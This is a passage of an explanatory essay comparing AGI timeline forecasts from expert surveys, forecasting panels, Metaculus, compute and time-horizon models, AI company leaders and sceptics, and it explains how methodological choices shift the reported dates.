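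One repair is to move extreme answers to a set limit before combining them, but the choice of limit then largely determines the result. Suppose Anna says 0%, Ben 30% and Carla 80%. If the lowest permitted answer is 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 11%. If it is 1%, the result is 21%, and if it is 10%, the result is 37%, which is also the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski similarly noticed that the team's arithmetic mean of the survey data roughly matched the geometric mean with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers those limits severe for a survey that specifically asked half its respondents when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

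The method can still suit other collections of forecasts. While updating a literature review on AI timelines for the research organization Epoch, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a different set of AGI forecasts and combined them by the geometric mean of odds. His results were close to those of the original combination, with slightly higher probabilities for early and late dates and slightly lower ones in between.

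### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski chose the median. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, reasoning that both questions are about when machines will be able to do all human work. More than twice as many people had forecast HLMI, so he drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two questions had equal weight. The table compares his result with his own rerun of the published method. For FAOL, the rerun gives a 50% date of 2110, six years earlier than the team's published date.

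| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A witness can therefore cite the same survey to say that researchers see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 or that they see a 20% chance by 2048. A legislator who heard each figure from a different witness would probably assume the witnesses were citing different surveys.

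Most of the change in the 50% date comes from pooling the answers to the two questions. When Adamczewski kept them apart and used the median, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. The raw HLMI answers are consistent with this. Among people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, compared with 17 from the mean of the curves. Among those who named probabilities, the median respondent gave 50% at 40 years, compared with 34 from the mean of the curves.

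Using the median instead of the mean matters more for the early and late dates. In all six cases that Adamczewski plotted, including HLMI, FAOL, truck drivers and surgeons, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later. This makes the combined forecast look more certain, even though none of the respondents had become surer of their views. His pooled curve climbs from 20% to 80% in 55 years, while the published HLMI curve takes 79 years and the FAOL curve almost 800.

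He thinks using the median has a large effect on the numbers, but his confidence that it improves on the mean is "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether it is applied to years or to probabilities, and he considers the mean reasonable too. He is highly confident in the flexible curves, but they barely change the forecast. The way answers are combined also complicates comparisons with other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answer, so its dates differ from those of AI Impacts partly because the two groups use different methods.

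He is moderately confident about the pooling, mainly because of how people use the results. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint of the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles are too few for a reliable percentage, and the first 20 results are not a random sample, but the count suggests that publishing two dates does not lead readers to quote both.

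A pooled date would make such selective quotation harder, but it is difficult to interpret because nobody knows why the two questions produced such different answers. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. If one question misled people, pooling mixes better answers with worse ones. Adamczewski replies that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should object to that too. This is a fair point about consistency, but those two framings at least use the same definition of the event. Readers learn more from 2047 and 2116, with their definitions, than from 2073 alone.

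His advice on wording is easier to accept. He suggests giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and urges people not to reduce the survey to the year with a 50% chance.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) described his report as an improvement on the earlier analysis and announced that his code was open to anyone who wanted to try other choices. The original analysis had required running a set of files by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds, but the figures reported from the December 2024 round again give separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

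### How much the experts disagree

The change Adamczewski is most confident about is adding a shaded area around the combined curve to show the middle half of the individual curves. The combined curve itself stays the same. For 2048, the shaded area runs from 1% to 60%. A quarter of respondents thought there was less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by then, and another quarter put the chance above 60%. For 2103, the area runs from 25% to 100%.

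Some of this spread comes from pooling two definitions and two framings, and Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist could call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But respondents disagreed widely even when answering the same question. Among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more.

The survey team's charts show a much narrower band around the combined curve, which readers can easily mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it estimates how much the average might have changed if different researchers had responded. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size at random from the existing answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. They repeated this many times, and the band covers the middle 95% of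 those averages.

The band gets narrower as the sample grows, even if people disagree as much as ever. As a rough rule, it extends on each side of the average by

1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary, and n is the number of people. Suppose that s is 35 percentage points for some year. With 461 respondents, the number who forecast HLMI in 2022, the average is accurate to within about 3.2 points either way. With the 1,714 of 2023 it is accurate to within 1.7 points. Grace and colleagues warn readers about exactly this in the caption to their chart, where they explain that the band is thinner in 2023 because the sample was larger and not because respondents' predictions had converged. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would, by Adamczewski's reckoning, cover almost the entire chart.

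The confidence band also excludes errors that would remain in a larger sample. The 17-year gap between the two framings of HLMI would have been about as wide with ten times as many respondents.

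## What do forecasting panels and prediction platforms say?

AI Impacts invites a new list of authors to each survey and pays them the same regardless of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month and offers prizes for accuracy. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, also scores forecasts for accuracy, but its users choose which questions to answer. The LEAP panel and Metaculus users give dates for general AI that are roughly two decades apart.

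### How the panel works

The institute wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the institute drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers from sources such as citation counts, conference papers and contributions to large AI models. Invitees could also recommend colleagues. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part.

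Two other groups answer the same questions. The first is 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Most of them finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, so they have proved themselves on near-term world events rather than on technology decades ahead. The second is 1,400 members of the public, most of whom come from the institute's earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

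Of the about 4,000 experts on the lists, 280 completed a survey. In industry, only 57 out of 1,640 did. The institute found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can only correct for measured traits, so it can't help if people who expect dramatic progress are keener to join, whatever their job or affiliation.

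The panel reaches some of the company researchers whom AI Impacts probably misses. Its industry members made similar forecasts to its economists and computer scientists. This is only weak evidence that adding company staff to a survey would not make its forecasts earlier, because just 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panelists also decline to answer questions on which they have inside information, so the panel's forecasts leave out some of the knowledge that makes company researchers worth asking.

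Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations. The institute uses the 1.7 million words participants wrote in the first three surveys to work out why they disagree.

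To score a probability, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A panelist who privately thinks an event is 80% likely, and says so, can expect a score of

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

If she exaggerates and says 100%, or hedges and says 60%, her expected score worsens to 0.20. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The institute uses another proper rule when it asks for a range. Under that rule, the penalty for setting the 25% point too high is three times the penalty for setting it too low by the same amount.

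Large prizes for the top performers could undo this incentive, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because a panelist who has to beat everybody else may do better with an extreme forecast. A more basic problem with AGI is that nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades. The institute plans to examine whether panelists who are accurate on short-range questions hold different views about the long run, but it has no proof yet that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts.

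### The AGI forecast

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means affordable commercial AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job. The median expert said 80%. Asked when this would happen if it did, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

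All of these years assume that the panel does reach agreement before 2100. To remove the assumption, one can multiply each probability by 0.8.

| By the end of | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls in 2057 or 2058. A witness who told a committee that the panel gave even odds of AGI by 2050 would be overstating its forecast.

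This calculation is only an illustration, because multiplying the medians of two questions does not necessarily give the median of the combined forecasts. In an invented panel of three, the first member gives a 60% chance that AGI ever arrives and, if it does, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. The second says 80% and 20%, and the third says 100% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's two answers gives overall chances of 54%, 16% and 50% for AGI by 2050, so the true median is 50%. If the real panelists who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, the late 2050s could be too late. The institute could settle this by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

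The adjustment widens the gap between the panel's forecast and the latest AI Impacts date for HLMI, 2042, which does not assume that HLMI will arrive. The gap is eight years when the panel's date is 2050, but about 15 years once the panel's condition is removed.

Under the panel's usual method, the range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another. Across the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from individuals' uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. If the AGI question is similar, a range that included both would be considerably wider than 26 years.

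The same survey was the first in which the institute repeated an earlier question. In the summer of 2025, it had asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in who responded cannot explain the rise. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

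In 2025, superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall than the experts did. By the spring of 2026, they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts' median forecast was 2030.

### Letting the panel decide

The institute prefers to settle its questions with published data or independent research. Where neither exists, it plans to ask panelists for their best estimate on the day a question is due to be settled and treat the combined answer as the result. Murphy and colleagues also describe methods that reward panelists based on how their answers compare with other people's, but they had not used these methods in the first three surveys.

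For AGI, a vote has a real advantage. No agreed test exists, and two forecasters who disagreed in 2026 could still be arguing in 2050 about which of them had been right. Once the institute promises to count votes, both are forecasting an event that either happens or doesn't. The cost is that they must now predict their colleagues as well as the technology:

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × P(majority agrees if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(majority agrees anyway)

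For instance, a panelist might be 85% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and think that the panel would recognize it nine times out of ten if it did exist and wrongly announce it one time in ten if it didn't. Her answer should then be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 78%. So the median expert's 80% is the chance that the panel says AGI exists, which can differ slightly from the chance that it does. The other 20% includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does.

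A majority might also take several years to accept that AGI had arrived, so the vote would come later than the technology. In 2025 the institute committed to running the panel for at least three years, not 75. Anyone forecasting a vote in 2065 has to imagine who would be voting and how strictly they would apply a standard fixed at the performance of professionals in 2025.

Another question that relied on panelists' judgments led to a public dispute in November 2025. The panel's first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant under slow progress, an effective collaborator under moderate progress, and matches or surpasses the best humans in most domains under rapid progress. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose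 rapid and 28% to choose slow. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. The panel's two numbers can differ just as much. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and 20% would choose it if progress had been slower. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then expect "rapid" to get an average of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the vote. Conversely, someone who expects "rapid" to get 23% of the vote must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

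The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these estimates by squared error, so the panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should report the average, 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error, she should report 20%, the vote in the more likely case. Few people would work this out during a survey. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question, and if others did too, the published averages mix answers to different questions.

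By early December the institute had corrected the report's wording, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell what each respondent meant. The institute's researchers defended asking about votes because they can score a prediction about a vote but not a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. They also said that their main findings rested on many other questions. Both points are reasonable, but the institute could also have asked for each expert's own probability, which is the number most readers wanted.

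Critics also complained that the survey offered no scenario slower than "slow" progress, which already included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take around eight hours. The researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the "slow" scenario.

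In a later survey, the institute used levels of progress as assumptions instead of asking how many panelists would choose each one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Because these forecasts assume a level of progress, they can't be used to judge which level is more likely. The 2026 AGI question avoids the earlier mistake in another way, because it is about the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote.

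### What Metaculus asks

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and users earn points for accuracy. When a question asks for a date, each user spreads probability across the possible dates. Metaculus averages each person's latest forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. The published median is the date by which the averaged forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. About 1,800 people are listed under an AGI question, but someone who answered in 2021 and never updated their forecast has little influence on the median.

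Metaculus users can also see the crowd's forecast, and the site's help text suggests that anyone far from it should ask what they might have overlooked. This may correct some careless answers, but it also makes agreement among users weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered separately.

The better known of the site's two AGI questions dates from January 2020. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four requirements. An older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists them in full. The system must pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a chatbot contest that has since ended. It must score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading. It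 must do as well as a 75th-percentile student on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Developers can demonstrate the system or make a credible statement that it meets the requirements. If people dispute the claim, Metaculus also relies on human judgment, with the question's author and two AI experts he chooses deciding by majority vote.

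The second question, about the "first general AI system", has stricter criteria. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, has a copy of the question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio as well as text. According to a blog post preserved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on long-term issues, the system must also have the robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari.

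| Date of reading | Source | Weakly general AI: median and middle half | First general AI: median and middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | Metaculus | May 2, 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | – |
| August 31, 2025 | Metaculus | April 19, 2027 (January 2026–June 2030) | – |
| October 30, 2025 | Anthony | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) |
| March 15, 2026 | Longterm Wiki | – | September 2032 |
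| Mid-2026 | Metaculus | September 3, 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 8, 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |

Both of the mid-2026 dates from Metaculus are far earlier than the LEAP panel's.

Much of that difference probably comes from what each asks people to forecast. A system could pass every test Metaculus sets for weakly general AI and still do accounting poorly, while LEAP's definition requires it to outperform a very good accountant and professionals in every other desk job. Superforecasters resemble keen Metaculus users more than most AI researchers do, yet they too give a date in the 2040s under LEAP's definition. But people who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time may also expect it sooner than people an institute recruits and pays.

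The Metaculus dates don't always fit together. In October 2025, the crowd's median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the October 2027 date for weakly general AI gives the summer of 2030, about three years before Metaculus's median for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question. Even so, a single careful forecaster would be unlikely to expect superintelligence before general AI, but a combined forecast can imply that order if different people answer each question.

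### Why the date moved later

Metaculus forecasts had already moved to much earlier dates before 2025. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Sarma and colleagues say that, overall, forecasts on the site's AGI questions fell from 50 years away to five, even for questions that require robotics. The forecast date for the harder question was still almost eight years away in October 2025, but only a little over four years away by mid-2026.

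The median for weakly general AI then moved later by about four and a half months between August 2025 and mid-2026, while AI was progressing rapidly. A median can move later simply because time passes without the event happening, so the shift may not reflect a loss of confidence.

In August 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by January 9, 2026 and a 50% chance by April 19, 2027. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the chance by the start of July 2026 was about 34%. The question was still open in mid-2026, so a consistent forecaster would discard that 34%. Her new median would be the date when the old curve reached 67%, halfway through the remaining 66%, which is about June 2029. The crowd's actual median in mid-2026 was September 2027, so the crowd had come to expect weakly general AI sooner than its old forecast implied.

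The question's requirements may still be making the forecast date later. One Manifold user explained a bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* by citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must do everything. AI companies have little commercial reason to train a flagship model on an old video game. A model trained on much of the web may also have seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it no matter how good it was at math. Once systems nearly have the required abilities, the date depends increasingly on whether a developer runs the tests or is willing to claim success.

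The harder question offers some support for this. Its median moved nine months earlier between October 2025 and March 2026, so forecasters were not becoming more pessimistic about general AI in general. But the requirements for weakly general AI were already in place when the median for that question slipped by six months between August and October 2025, so they can explain the change only if forecasters began to read them more strictly or to doubt that anyone would run the tests. Metaculus could test this by asking for a separate date for each of the four requirements. If the strict rules are the cause, the dates for the video game and the SAT should be much later than the date for the Turing test.

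## What dates do modellers, company leaders and sceptics give?

Modellers write down the assumptions behind their dates, which survey respondents and Metaculus users don't have to do. A reader who disagrees with a model's result can therefore find the assumption responsible and change it. Compute-based models project how much computation developers will be able to afford, and trend-based models project how well AI will perform on some measured task.

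### Models based on computation

Compute-based forecasting of AI largely began with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now at METR. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Cotra based most of her estimates of the computation required on biology. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. Repeating the work of every nervous system in the history of evolution would take roughly 10^41 operations. She assigned probabilities to several such estimates and got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

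Suppose that training the system would take R operations with today's methods, and that the largest affordable training run is A. If computation per dollar, budgets and the efficiency of algorithms grow each year by factors of p, s and a, the wait is

years = log(R / A) / log(p × s × a)

For example, R might be 1,000 times A. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, while budgets and efficiency each double every year, A reaches R in four years. If budgets stop growing, it takes between six and seven years.

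Forecasters can measure the growth rates, but they have to guess R, the computation needed to train human-level AI, and estimates based on biology span 17 orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now give central dates in the 2030s. They want outsiders to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested, because the results already influence policy and investment.

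### Models based on trends

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. A simple forecast therefore needs a current horizon H0, a threshold H at which AI could automate the work in question, and a doubling time d:

months = d × log2(H / H0)

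Suppose that in October 2026 AI can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, and that automating research requires it to complete tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The task length must grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. AI would reach the threshold in February 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in November 2030 if each takes seven.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
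|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon grows without limit as month 40 approaches. Forecasters who look at the same measurements disagree strongly about whether doubling times shrink like this.

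### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Kokotajlo's group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then its own development during 2027. That December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his forecast was now around 2030.

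By April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had shifted their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a revised series with a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to repeated claims by AI company researchers that automated research was close.

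Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder. He had assumed it would have to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the task length to one year. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. Unlike the doubling time, which comes from measurements, the threshold is a judgment, because no company has yet replaced its engineers and shown how capable an AI must be to do their work.

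By August the group had become less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is now U0, an automated coder requires U, and the quantity "uplift minus 1" doubles every d months, then

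months = d × log2((U − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift from AI of 2 at present and 20 for the automated coder, with the gain (uplift minus one) doubling every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the formula puts the automated coder in May 2029 if uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was also partly a judgment. The employee surveys suggested about 3.5 months, and he lengthened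 it partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The August forecasts combined time horizons, uplift and company revenue, with each author choosing how much weight to give each method.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
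| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate pauses. Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed about the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates were almost 20 years apart. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar results. I would find this more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

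### The November revisions

Many of these dates moved again after November 5, 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

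METR cautioned that the doubling comes from an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone as the point at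 which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Only six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had given senators even odds that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. The change had much the same cause as the group's move to later dates the previous December. Both times, the group changed its view of how much AI speeds up research before AI can do all of it.

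They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. To get the earliest date, they ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The date moved later when they also required the effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May. The mid-2028 date came from extending employees' estimates of how much AI helped them. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The modellers published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

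Other forecasters changed their minds too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by the news site Defense One on November 19, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down (thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

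These revisions are not independent. Lifland works with Kokotajlo, and Cotra, who works for METR, is married to Christiano. Mother Jones also found that most people in this community still thought the extreme risks were years away, not months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the new dates are an improvement but some people are overreacting. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and forecasters should not have needed METR's report to believe them.

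### What company leaders have said

Company leaders usually give a date without a model or a probability. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Taken literally, "almost all things" includes physical work, which would make what he predicts close to HLMI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects this and other statements. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and would "100%" be more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030.

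Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true. It also faults Anthropic for defining the event loosely and for not predicting any intermediate steps, which would have let outsiders check AI's progress before the deadline.

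OpenAI wants to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", and it claims to be making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company can set a target that it thinks it has only a modest chance of meeting, so March 2028 is not necessarily OpenAI's median date. An AI that advances the field could also fall well short of replacing every human researcher.

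In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the future. Common Dreams reports that he described systems that could become 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. He gave no date for superintelligence, though many readers took the post as a forecast for 2027. The year he mentioned is the time people have to act. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

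Executives have inside knowledge, but they gain from persuading investors that AGI is near. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish was more careful than most executives in his response to METR's report. He agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

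### The case for later dates

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the short-timeline view into three claims: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Critics who expect later dates often accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

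Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text contains too little information about the physical world and predicting words does not teach a system to plan. If he is right, success at coding is weak evidence of when AI will match people at everything. His argument weakens forecasts of automated AI research less, because most of that research happens on computers.

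Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that language models make too many basic errors to be trusted with work that has to be right. This is a fair objection to forecasts based on tasks that AI completes only half the time. In November 2025, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Trump's second term. He cited Kokotajlo's move to later dates, which Kokotajlo has since reversed. But Kokotajlo's shift from 2027 to 2030 and back within two years also gives Marcus some reason to call the original reasoning thin.

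Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Asked what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work", according to a text preserved by Longterm Wiki. By December, new coding agents had made him more impressed with AI's coding ability. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him as saying that programming was being "dramatically refactored", but this remark does not give a new date for AGI.

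The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow because its inputs will become harder to increase. Companies could expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very quickly while it was a small part of training costs, but once it becomes a large part, every further tenfold increase is expensive. In the earlier example of the compute-based formula, a halt in budget growth alone lengthened the wait from four years to more than six.

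Naam raises a different objection, about the tasks in METR's tests, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He says the gap is growing, because the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal data rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

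Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds shorter horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies, by a factor of two or three, but no sign that the gap is growing quickly. It estimates that the horizon on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The disagreement over growth matters more than the size of the gap, because a constant threefold gap delays any threshold by about six months if the doubling time is four months. If the gap is growing, the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and the delay increases with every doubling.

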